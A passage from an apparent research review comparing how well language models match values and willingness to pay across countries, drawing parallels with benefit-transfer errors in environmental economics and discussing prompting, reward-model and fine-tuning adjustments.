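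The average distance between a model and a respondent was about 0.36, four times the difference between Sweden and Bulgaria. Much of that distance would remain whatever the model answered, because people in the same country disagree with one another. A model can also raise its score without matching anyone's values by choosing the middle of each scale, which is never far from any answer. Mistral Large, which had the second-highest score, tended to do this. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' 20 answers, the scores changed noticeably, but the differences between countries were stable.

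Gaps between groups of people were smaller than the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, and people who felt financially comfortable scored 0.04 higher than those who were struggling most. Men and women differed by less than 0.01.

To test whether differences in population makeup fully explain the differences between countries, the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to give every country roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics. The spread of the national averages fell by only 1 to 15 per cent, depending on the model. Ready and colleagues found something similar in their five-country health survey: measurable characteristics did not explain why people in some countries would pay more.

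The researchers required the models to answer in English with a number and did not vary the wording, although Khan and colleagues have shown that changing the format can shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Wightman and colleagues also left out eight questions that at least one model refused every time. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the full differences between countries may be larger.

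### Models that know which country they are answering for

Other studies cover more of the world, but they test whether a model can represent people in different countries when given their nationality, which is not quite an unadjusted transfer.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, gave nine open models from 2023 and 2024 a short description of a person, such as a young woman from Ethiopia, and asked them to answer 160 World Values Survey questions as that person would. They did this for 2,420 groups in 59 countries. They then compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the share of real respondents who chose it, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match.

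The average score across countries ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, depending on the model. For any one model, the worst-represented country scored 80 to 87 per cent as high as the best-represented one. The errors (one minus the score) differ more than the scores. For the most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, the best and worst scores work out at about 0.80 and 0.66, which gives errors of 0.20 and 0.34. The worst-represented country's error is therefore about 1.7 times that of the best-represented one. For the other eight models, the ratio is between 1.3 and 1.4.

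The models represented Australia, North America and Europe best, and did worse on Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better-rated governments.

One survey question asked how much people trust their family. About 60 per cent of Americans and more than 95 per cent of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, but GLM-4-9B predicted about 40 per cent for both. If Americans are the study population, about 20 points of the error for Iraq are misfit, which also affects the prediction for Americans, and the other 35 or so are the population gap. Telling the model that it was answering for an Iraqi did not reduce the part of the error due to that gap.

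Jian and colleagues also tested whether training on preference data changes how well models represent different countries. They trained five models with two methods, using either human or AI judgements, and repeated the survey for all 59 countries. Most of the trained models were no more accurate than before, and in most cases accuracy was no more even across countries. Training on human judgements generally preserved accuracy better than training on AI judgements, but it did not reliably make accuracy more even.

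This and the finding by Durmus and colleagues suggest that a language model's study population consists of its raters and the people who wrote the text it learned from. Nobody sampled or surveyed those writers. The evidence is limited because the models that Jian and colleagues started from had already had some training to follow instructions. The experiment also did not compare raters from different countries, so it cannot show how much difference the raters' nationality makes.

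### Predicting how satisfied people are

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict individuals' life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave the models details such as age, income, health and country for 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries. Life satisfaction is not a value, but an adviser that misjudges what makes people in a country content could easily give them bad advice.

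The models' predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points. An ordinary regression using the same kinds of information was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other respondents in the same survey.

The models also understated the differences between countries. Among people with similar incomes, health and other characteristics, those in the most satisfied country scored about three points higher than those in the least satisfied one. In the models' predictions, the difference was typically no more than one point. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than the models predicted, and Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans were less satisfied. The largest errors were for Ethiopia in three of the four models and for Mexico in the fourth, Gemma.

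Some of the error came from applying the same relationships everywhere. Income affects life satisfaction more in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same effect in rich and poor ones. A function transfer has the same weakness when its coefficients do not hold in the policy population.

### A very long tail based on very few people

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported the largest differences between countries, using *MVPBench*, a test that originally covered 75 countries. They started with what participants in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset said they wanted from a chatbot, such as creativity, factual accuracy or safety. GPT-4o then wrote questions to suit each participant, each with one answer that matched their preferences and one that went against them. The tested models received the question and a profile of the participant, including their country of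 birth, and an AI judge decided whether each response suited that person.

A revised version covered 74 countries and five models. Depending on the model, 83 to 95 per cent of responses suited participants born in Portugal, compared with 6 to 28 per cent for Brazil and 0 to 6 per cent for Honduras. The other studies contain no evidence that models suit Brazilians this poorly.

Small samples probably explain these results. The 1,396 participants supplied an average of 17 questions each, and the reported figures for Brazil and Honduras (0, 5.6 and 27.8 per cent) match 0, 1 and 5 successes out of 18. Each country's result may therefore come from one person. None of the PRISM participants lived in Brazil, so any who were born there had moved abroad. Liang and colleagues warn that some countries have few participants and that the results are not national estimates.

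### Moral choices in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) found much less evidence that models serve some populations worse than others. The researchers used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million judgements on whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. 130 countries had enough participants to include. The researchers translated similar dilemmas into 107 languages and put them to 19 models. They then compared how often people and models showed each of six preferences, such as saving the young over the old, humans over pets, and larger groups over smaller ones. They matched languages to countries by the number of speakers.

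Few models closely matched people's choices, but most did no worse in languages with fewer speakers. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a misalignment score of 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish, on a scale from 0 to 2.45 where lower is better. A country's level of development was also not strongly related to its score.

This measure penalises decisive models. GPT-4o mini did worst, partly because it nearly always made the same choice in each kind of dilemma, while people were divided. For instance, it chose to save humans over pets every time. It therefore simulates the public poorly, but its advice isn't necessarily bad.

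A model can also seem evenly aligned when a study covers only a few large countries. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports only slight differences between five nations, but these include the US, the UK, China and Germany, which all produce a lot of text for models to learn from.

### How much variation lies between countries

If values vary much more within countries than between them, adapting a model to each country can help only to a limited extent. Researchers disagree about how large the national differences are. According to Wightman and colleagues' summary of the debate, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz argued in 2011 that values do vary much more within countries. Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations shape values more strongly than do demographic differences within them or religions that cross borders.

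Jian and colleagues compared real answers to the World Values Survey from groups that differed in only one respect. Groups from different countries had an average divergence of 0.48, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for groups that differed in gender, age, education or income. Some groups had just over ten members, so chance inflates all these figures, but country clearly mattered most. The comparison doesn't measure how much people within the same group disagree.

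The life satisfaction data vary both between countries and between individuals within a country. Similar people in different countries could differ by about three points on average, a large national effect. The regression, which used a person's country along with many other details, was still off by 1.37 points for a typical individual.

In the European study, country alone explained 7.3 per cent of the variation in individual alignment scores for Mistral Large, 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15 to 22 per cent for the other eight models. Fifteen personal characteristics together explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and all fifteen characteristics combined explained less than half of the variation for every model.

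If every country had the same average score and nothing else changed, the standard deviation of individual scores would fall by only 4 to 15 per cent, so most of the inequality in how well these models fit people would remain.

But these percentages describe variation in alignment, not in values. Suppose a model always answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, everyone in one country answers 2, and everyone in another answers 8. Country then explains all the variation in values and none of the variation in alignment, because the model is three points from everybody. Adapting its answer to each country would still make it fit everyone perfectly.

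The share of variation in values can mislead too. Suppose two countries of equal size answer a question with two possible answers, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that prefer A. If p̄ is the average of the two, the share of the variation that lies between the countries is

between-country share = (p₁ − p₂)² / (4 × p̄ × (1 − p̄))

The next table compares this share with the avoidable loss in the second country when the model always gives the response most people in the first country prefer.

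| Prefer A in the first country | Prefer A in the second country | Variation between countries | Avoidable loss in the second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 4% | 20 points |
| 70% | 40% | 9% | 20 points |
| 95% | 55% | 21% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 64% | 80 points |

In the first row, 96 per cent of the variation is within countries, but adapting the model would still help a fifth of the second country's people. In the third row, differences between countries account for five times as much of the variation, yet adapting the model would help nobody because the majority in both countries prefers A. A developer therefore needs to know on which questions the majority preference differs between countries, and the overall split of variation doesn't show this.

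Wightman and colleagues repeated their analysis with 21 questions about personal values, such as how important it is to be rich, follow tradition or avoid danger. For most models, country explained much less of the variation than it did in the full set, which also covers political and social issues. So adjusting a model for country would probably improve its answers about gender equality or climate policy more than its advice on whether to take a risky job.

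### How the pattern compares with benefit transfer

The median transfer error in economics is moderate, at 39 per cent in Kaul and colleagues' review, but some errors are far larger. The studies of language models use measures too different to combine into a single median.

| Study | Countries | Models | What the models knew about the person | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
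| Wightman and colleagues | 30 | 10 | Nothing | Alignment 0.09 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria |
| Jian and colleagues | 59 | 9 | Country and two other characteristics | Largest error 1.3 to 1.7 times the smallest |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 64 | 4 | Country and many other characteristics | Real differences of up to 3 points, predicted differences of about 1 |
| Liang and colleagues, revised version | 74 | 5 | A profile, including country of birth | From 0 to more than 90 per cent of responses suitable |
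| Jin and colleagues | 130 | 19 | Language only | No strong link with development |

Excluding the tiny samples in MVPBench, no country is an extreme outlier. In the European study and the 59-country study, a model that fits one country moderately badly also fits the others moderately badly, though the fit is somewhat worse for some countries.

The tail is missing partly because of how researchers measure the errors. Alignment and similarity scores run from 0 to 1, so they cannot produce an error of several thousand per cent. They are also averages over dozens of questions, whereas each of the economists' errors usually concerns a single value. Errors on single questions are more comparable to the economists' errors, and some are very large. When Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B in English to answer as Jordanians choosing between freedom and security, it gave freedom a probability of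 100 per cent, although 90 per cent of Jordanians in the survey chose security. Such errors could harm an adviser's users in Jordan even if the model's average score for the country looked acceptable.

In both fields, poorer populations tend to have larger errors. In the river survey by Bateman and colleagues, Lithuania had by far the largest error when they transferred the mean. Among language models, the worst-served populations include Bulgarians, Iraqis and Ethiopians. The causes probably differ. Percentage errors tend to be large where households can pay little, while language models are trained on less text from countries where fewer people are online. The trolley study is the main exception to this pattern.

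National surveys may also overstate an AI adviser's errors for the people who use it. In Europe, the models fitted educated and financially comfortable people better than others. If the Ethiopians who use an adviser are richer and better educated than most, the adviser may suit them better than the national figures suggest. Its fit could then worsen as poorer people start to use it.

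## Adjusting a model to a country

Developers can adjust a model to a country with very little local data or with a great deal. The methods range from only telling the model which country the user lives in to collecting new judgements from people there and training the model on them.

### Naming the country in the prompt

The simplest method puts a sentence such as "You are a citizen of Egypt" before the question. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) tested it on five open models, using ten international survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride. They plotted each set of ten answers as a point on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. They used survey data to place each country's real population on the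 same map, and measured the error as the distance between the two points.

Naming the country had a consistent effect on these models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites an earlier test by Tao and colleagues, in which naming the country brought later versions of GPT closer to the population in 71 to 81 per cent of countries and did not help in the rest. Eren and colleagues also had software rewrite the prompt to minimise the distance between the model and the population. This worked better than the handwritten sentence in most cases, but it requires survey answers from the country.

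Naming the country in the prompt is like a unit transfer with a correction, except that nobody has calculated the correction. An economist who adjusts a British value for Georgian incomes looks up those incomes, while a developer who names Georgia relies on whatever the model learned about Georgians from its training text.

Models' knowledge of populations is coarse, according to *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026). Prompts asking models to forecast a population's answers worked best for Arabic-speaking populations, India, China, Colombia and Kenya, whose answers differ from those of English-speaking countries on many questions. For Britain, Canada and the US, the prompts still changed the models' answers substantially but often brought them hardly any closer to people's actual answers.

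Some simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. Suppose an unadjusted model matches the study population, and the adjustment moves it by λ times the real difference between the populations. If s and p are again the shares of the study and policy populations who prefer response A, then

remaining error = |1 − λ| × |p − s|

The adjustment is exactly right if λ is 1, and worse than no adjustment if λ is more than 2. If 70 per cent of the study population and 40 per cent of the policy population prefer A, a shift of 45 points is too large but still halves the error, from 30 points to 15. If 65 per cent of the policy population prefer A instead, a shift of only 15 points doubles the error, from 5 points to 10. An adjustment between similar countries therefore has to be precise to reduce the error. So Bateman and colleagues' rule for rivers, which is to transfer a plain mean between similar populations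 and a function between dissimilar ones, seems to hold for prompts too.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models on six countries. Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of them. But GPT-5's distance from Americans fell only from 87.1 to 82.8, and the models did significantly worse than expected for France.

### Prompting in the country's language

Users rarely state their nationality, but the language they write in is a clue. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested six Google and OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, then compared the share of imaginary respondents in favour with real survey results across many topics.

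The best correlations were only about 0.4. When prompted in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. In Danish, three models were closer to American opinion, and in Portuguese none were. More fluent models did not reliably fit local opinion better. Google's did in all four languages, but OpenAI's did only in English, and in Dutch they fitted worse.

Consistency was a better predictor, as models that took the same positions when the researchers varied the prompt fitted people better. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

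*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared the effects of naming a country in the prompt and writing the prompt in its language, for China and the US. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Naming China in an English prompt improved the fit with Chinese people by 29.8 per cent, and naming it in a Chinese prompt added 7.5 per cent to the benefit of using Chinese. Naming the US in a Chinese prompt improved the fit with Americans by only 1.5 per cent. Results varied widely between models, so a developer would have to test each combination of model, language and country.

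### Predicting answers from personal traits

The method closest to function transfer replaces the national label with a list of characteristics. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict people's answers to the World Values Survey from 11 traits, including age, income, education, occupation, religion and country. The training data covered 16 questions and ten countries. For each question, the researchers discarded any group of people who had identical traits but gave different answers.

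During training, the model writes out how a person's traits bear on the question, evaluates each possible answer and chooses one. The training algorithm rewards it when the choice matches the person's real answer. This stage corresponds to an economist's estimation of coefficients. To use the model in a new country, a developer enters the traits of the people there, as an economist would enter their incomes and distances to the river.

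Zhu and colleagues tested this on eight countries missing from the training data, including Nigeria, Iran, Vietnam and Australia. For four models, from smallest to largest, the share of answers predicted exactly rose by 16.2, 10.7, 2.8 and 5.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that personal traits largely determine values across borders and that country labels matter less.

The test does not establish this. Country was still one of the 11 traits, so the models could use information about Nigerians from their earlier training. They could also have improved by learning how people usually answer these questions. A model that had learned only that most people everywhere call their family very important, and nothing about how traits affect values, would do better in Nigeria. The smallest models improved most, which fits this explanation. It would be useful to compare them with a model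 that ignores traits and always gives the most common answer from the training countries, the equivalent of a unit transfer.

Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, improved almost as much in new countries as in the original ones at predicting individuals' answers, but much less at predicting how a population's answers were distributed. Its exact matches rose by 11.5 points in the new countries and by 12.8 points for new groups in the original countries. The distance between its predicted distribution of answers and the real one fell by only 0.014 in the new countries, compared with 0.044 in the original ones.

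Relationships learned on one question did not always carry over to another, even when the two looked alike. Training on a question about confidence in the police improved predictions about confidence in the courts by 13 points, but training on trust in people one knows made predictions about trust in strangers 6 points worse. On five other new questions, accuracy rose by 0 to 3.2 points.

People's traits are also of limited use in predicting their answers. After training, the largest model exactly predicted 48.6 per cent of answers for new groups in the original countries, about the same as GPT-4o without this training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites research by Hu and Collier in which personal characteristics explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks.

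*ACE-Align* (2026) describes another trait-based method and reports better scores in all 14 countries tested. Countries with low initial scores gained the most. Egypt's score rose from 67.6 to 80.2 and Nigeria's from 73.8 to 84.7, while New Zealand's rose only from 82.2 to 83.7. Japan gained the least, 1.4 points, although it started close to the average.

### Training a reward model on one country's preferences

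A developer with some local preference data can use it to correct a reward model trained mostly on other people. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) did this for seven countries in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset. They first looked for preferences specific to each country. When a local rater chose one response over another, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the general reward model's scores, r, into the probability P that people would make the same choice.

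The researchers kept the pair only if P was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, they kept just the pairs on which the general model favoured the other response. They then gave each remaining pair a weight in training:

weight = min(1, e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β))

The constant β controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. If β is 1 and the general model scores the rejected response 0.7 points higher, P is 0.33, so the pair stays in with a weight of 0.5. If the gap is 3 points, the weight is only 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement probably reflects a real difference in taste, while an extreme one is more likely to be a mistake.

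The forest study by Leon-Gonzalez and Scarpa also combined a small local sample with data from elsewhere. The next table shows how often a reward model gave the higher score to the response that people in the country preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Country | General model | Trained on all the country's pairs | Filtered and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
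| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

Most of the improvement came from using local data of any kind, and the filtering and weighting added 1.3 points on average. The gains nearly disappeared with Tülu 3, a larger and newer reward model, which was right 62.6 per cent of the time before any adjustment and 63.0 per cent with the best version of the method. Using a better general model improved accuracy nearly as much as adapting the weaker one to each country.

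These differences are uncertain because the test groups were small. Oh and colleagues set aside 15 per cent of each country's participants for testing and included countries with as few as about 21 participants, so the smallest test groups would have had about three people.

It is also unclear whether the filter finds national preferences. It compares a country's raters with one reward model, but the relevant comparison is with raters in other countries. In one pair the filter kept, a South African preferred an answer that gave the number of countries with the death penalty over one that said a precise number was difficult to give. Many people elsewhere would surely make the same choice. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the filter should not be taken to capture authentic cultural values.

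### Training on different groups' ratings

The most demanding method is to recruit new raters from every group that matters and train the model on their judgements, which is the counterpart of running a new valuation survey. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender.

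The researchers trained seven models on the ratings of one group at a time, then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was about the same size. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

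So a model does pick up something from the group whose ratings train it. But conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants had, which suggests that the groups used different standards. GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard to every model, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings might suit conservatives better and still get a lower score. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask members of each group to judge the trained models. They also did not train separate American and German models, so the experiment cannot show how much a rater's country matters.

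Ali and colleagues found that raters' disagreements are useful in training. At least two people judged each response, and they differed about 85 per cent of the time. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than training on the majority rating, and about six times as much as training only on responses that everyone rated alike. Sample size may explain part of the sixfold difference, because requiring full agreement discards most of the data.

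Zhu and colleagues found the opposite. Their predictions were slightly better when they removed groups whose members disagreed (47.9 per cent) than when they used the majority answer (46.5 per cent). But they had also removed the same kind of disagreement from the test data, which makes the task easier for a model trained without it.

### Whether everyday preferences carry opinions with them

Collecting political opinions is sensitive, so a developer might prefer to gather ratings of ordinary conversations and hope that a model trained on them also learns the country's wider values. Researchers tested this on a small scale with PRISM participants from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. They took about 600 preferences per country from conversations on neutral topics and trained a separate copy of a small model on each country's preferences. They then gave each copy the survey questions used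 by Durmus and colleagues and compared its answers with those of people in all four countries.

The opinions did not carry over to the copies. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British copies were about 0.02 closer to their own country than to the average of the others, while the Chilean and Mexican copies were 0.03 and 0.02 further away. None of these differences was statistically significant. All four copies were closest to American and British opinion, which alone would produce this pattern. Even their writing styles barely differed. A statistical classifier told American from British output only 53 per cent of the time.

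The model had just half a billion parameters, and a larger one with more data might behave differently. Oh and colleagues did report an improvement. Their reward models, trained on PRISM conversations, came closer to survey opinion in three of the four countries they report, with an average similarity of 90 per cent instead of 83. But they chose those four countries because the method had already worked well there. They also didn't check whether the Chilean model fitted Chileans better than the Mexican model did, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with nationality. Until someone runs that check on a larger model, a developer who wants a model to reflect Chilean political views should ask Chileans about politics.

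### Surface features that mislead elsewhere

Bateman and colleagues also concluded that a variable can improve a model's fit in one population but increase its error in another. They recommended keeping only variables with a basis in theory. Developers can't easily do this with a language model, because they don't specify which features of the preferred responses it learns from.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models learn the value behind a person's choices or a feature that happens to coincide with it. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has understood the patient will recommend any doctor who takes time to explain the options, while one that has learned the coincidence will recommend family doctors.

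In the experiment, models saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always preferred, for example, an AI tool that avoided harm and used formal language to one that was fair and informal. The models then predicted the user's choice between an informal tool that avoided harm and a formal one that was fair. Across nine models, predictions followed the underlying value only 30 per cent of the time. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse. Explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure to only 33 per cent.

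In this deliberately extreme test, the value and the surface feature predicted the user's earlier choices equally well, so neither prediction was strictly wrong. Real preferences are rarely so perfectly confounded. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and all of them learned from examples in the prompt, without further training. Guessing would have followed the value half the time, and the models followed it less often than that, so they clearly leaned towards the surface feature. For a developer moving preferences between countries, the danger is that a surface feature coincides with a value among the raters but not among the users.

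Reward models can have the same fault. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited answers to questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Some edits changed the cultural content but kept labels such as the culture's name. Others removed the label, rephrased the answer or translated it. The best reward models' scores changed mainly when the content did. Weaker models' scores responded more to labels, wording and language, so using them to train a model could teach it to mention a culture often without getting it right. Training a reward model to write down culturally specific criteria before judging made it less sensitive to these surface changes.

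### Countries that adjustment leaves worse off

Accuracy can improve on average while falling for some countries. Training Oh and colleagues' reward model on South Africans' preferences made it 2.3 points less accurate for South Africans. With Tülu 3, accuracy fell by 1.9 points for South Africans, and it also fell for Australia and very slightly for Israel. There were so few test participants that these losses, and some of the gains, could be due to chance.

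*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* looked for side effects on other populations. The researchers compared three models with 63 groups in three countries, defined by sex, age and education, and then trained the models on survey answers from the five groups they fitted worst. This took fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For Bielik, a Polish model, misfit fell by 16.8 per cent and all five groups benefited. But after training, the groups it fitted worst were all elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans.

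The paper concludes that the training redistributed bias instead of removing it. A change in which group ranks last does not prove this alone, because elderly Chinese people would also rank last if their fit stayed the same while the Americans' improved. Either way, a developer who checks only the targeted groups will not notice which group is now served worst.

### Stereotyping

An adjustment can also move a model in the right direction but too far, which happens in the formula above when λ is greater than 1. Oh and colleagues produced an example by training reward models only on the pairs where local raters disagreed with the general model, without reducing the weight of extreme disagreements. The models learned how the raters differed from everyone else but lost much of what the raters shared with them. Accuracy on pairs of that kind rose to 63 per cent, compared with 27 per cent after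 training on all the country's pairs. Accuracy on the country's preferences as a whole fell to 47 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

Another kind of stereotyping treats everyone in a country as its typical citizen. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) measured how well models matched cultural groups and how varied their answers were. Fine-tuning on cultural data raised the alignment scores by 1.7 to 11.9 points, depending on the model, but the variety of answers collapsed in every case. The paper suggests that the models may have improved by converging on one dominant pattern, without a finer understanding of the culture.

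If an adviser must give everyone the same response, it is reasonable to choose the one most people prefer. Using that majority preference to make assumptions about the person asking is harmful. Suppose 80 per cent of a country's people are religious, and a model adjusted to that country treats every user there as devout. The model may fit the country better on average than an unadjusted one and still give worse advice to the 20 per cent who are not religious.

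Applying only part of the adjustment can work better than applying all of it. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) represents what a model learns about a culture as a vector that developers can scale up or down. Models with the scale set to 0.7 exaggerated cultural differences less than fully fine-tuned models and matched the cultures better. Their descriptions of everyday activities such as eating were at least as faithful in 15 of 16 countries.

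## AI advisers that estimate what something is worth to a user

Most questions researchers have asked language models so far did not include a price. When a user asks whether something is worth its price, the answer implies a sum of money. Researchers can compare that sum with what people say they would pay, and the percentage error means the same thing as it does in benefit transfer.

### A referendum on cleaner rivers

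Alexander and Kling ran the closest test of this kind in September 2026. They gave six models the text of a published survey in which households along the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers had voted on plans to improve water quality, each funded by a yearly tax for five years. They told each model that it was advising a four-person household with a stated income and asked for a Yes or No vote. An adviser that recommends paying less for a larger improvement has made a mistake, whereas people who answer that way may just have found the question hard.

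The survey grades water from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). Each plan would raise every area by one level, bring all areas up to at least Level 3, or bring all areas up to at least Level 2. The improvement would happen in the household's own watershed, in another watershed of the same size, or across the whole study region, which is about 25 times larger. Alexander and Kling posed each of these nine scenarios ten times at every combination of ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. They collected 16,200 votes in total.

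They took a model's WTP to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were Yes. As a second estimate, they fitted the curve

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β × tax))

and used α/β, the tax at which Yes and No are equally likely.

Nobody knows the correct values, but economic theory predicts how the votes should change. First, support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not respond to the tax at all in the first round, voting Yes all 600 times, even when a household earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted Yes 87 per cent of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the other watershed would benefit, but voted Yes at almost any price when the household's own would. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved as predicted throughout, with Yes votes falling to 0 and 8 per cent at $3,000.

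WTP should also rise with the size of the improvement. Bringing all water up to Level 2 achieves everything that Level 3 does and more, and the models gave it at least as high a WTP, with one exception that was within sampling error. They also gave a higher WTP for the household's own watershed than for the other one in all 33 comparisons. But in five of eight comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave a lower WTP for the whole region than for the household's own watershed, which is only part of the region. Sonnet 5 and Terra never did. Finally, WTP should rise with income, and it didn't fall in any of 69 comparisons.

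The two newest models passed every test that Alexander and Kling could score, but their values were far from those of the people surveyed. The table shows the estimates for a one-level improvement and a household earning $75,000, about the average in the human sample.

| Where the water improves | People surveyed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own watershed | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
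| Other watershed | $165 | $462 | $925 |
| Whole region | $300 | $1,463 | $2,066 |

Across the nine scenarios, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human means, and Terra's about six times. Treated as transfer errors, these would be roughly 300 and 500 per cent, which would count as outliers in the review by Kaul and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because the respondents' own watersheds varied in size. But Sonnet 5 would recommend a tax of $1,000 a year for a local improvement that the average respondent valued at about a third of that amount.

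### How the advice changes with income

Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the two models' values imply an income elasticity of willingness to pay between 1.0 and 2.2. Surveys of people usually find elasticities well below 1, and Drupp and colleagues found an average of 0.59 for ecosystem services.

Suppose that households earning $75,000 would pay $300 a year for cleaner water and that the true elasticity is 0.5. An adviser whose estimate is four times too high at that income would give the following figures.

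| Household income | True value | Adviser with elasticity 1.0 | Adviser with elasticity 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | $300 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $35,000 | $205 | $560 | $224 |
| $20,000 | $155 | $320 | $66 |

The real difference between the first two households is $95, but the advisers put it at $640 or $976. If the tax is $400, both households should vote No. The adviser with an elasticity of 2.2 gets this right for the poorer household but tells the richer one to vote Yes. At an income of $20,000 the same adviser makes the opposite mistake and would turn down a tax of $100 that the household would gladly pay. (The last row assumes that the elasticity stays the same below $35,000, the lowest income tested.)

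An adviser like this would exaggerate the difference between rich and poor users. Comparing averages could miss the error, because values that are too high for some users can offset values that are too low for others. The error could be much larger between countries. For a household with a tenth of the income, an elasticity of 2.2 divides the value by about 158, while 0.59 divides it by about 4. Nobody has tested whether the models apply the same pattern to households outside the US.

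Alexander and Kling list several limits. They tested one survey about one good. Because the highest tax was $3,000, they could not measure higher values, and many comparisons passed by default. With only ten votes at each tax level, a vote share near one half has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Some income comparisons combine votes from models that had no dated version names, and the votes were collected a week apart, so the models may have changed in between. The prompt always listed No first, which would have inflated the values if it made Yes more likely.

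They also note that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. A fixed share would produce an income elasticity of exactly 1, the bottom of the range they found.

A model's advice can change when it is asked for a sum instead of a vote. In an earlier round, Haiku named maximum taxes of $575 to $1,650 for a household earning $100,000, although it had voted for a $3,000 tax on behalf of a poorer household. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it was allowed to reason before naming a sum.

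### Values inferred from travel choices

High values also occur for private goods, such as hotel features. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* had three models choose between hotel rooms in Hong Kong for a user, 240 times in each set-up, and estimated each feature's value from the prices the models accepted. In an earlier study, human guests valued access to the hotel's club at HK$437. The estimate was about twice that for Gemini 3.1 Pro, three times for GPT-4o and four times for Llama 3.3 70B. For a harbour view, the estimates for all three models were lower than the guests' value.

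These values depended heavily on how the prompt described the room. Leaving the club's breakfast and evening cocktails out of the description roughly halved the value of access. Adding a few words about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. A hotel could therefore raise what an adviser will pay by writing a longer description. Paraphrasing the whole prompt changed Gemini's values little but sometimes made Llama's negative. In the 2026 version of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi found that for some smaller models, wording and formatting can matter as much as a real change in price.

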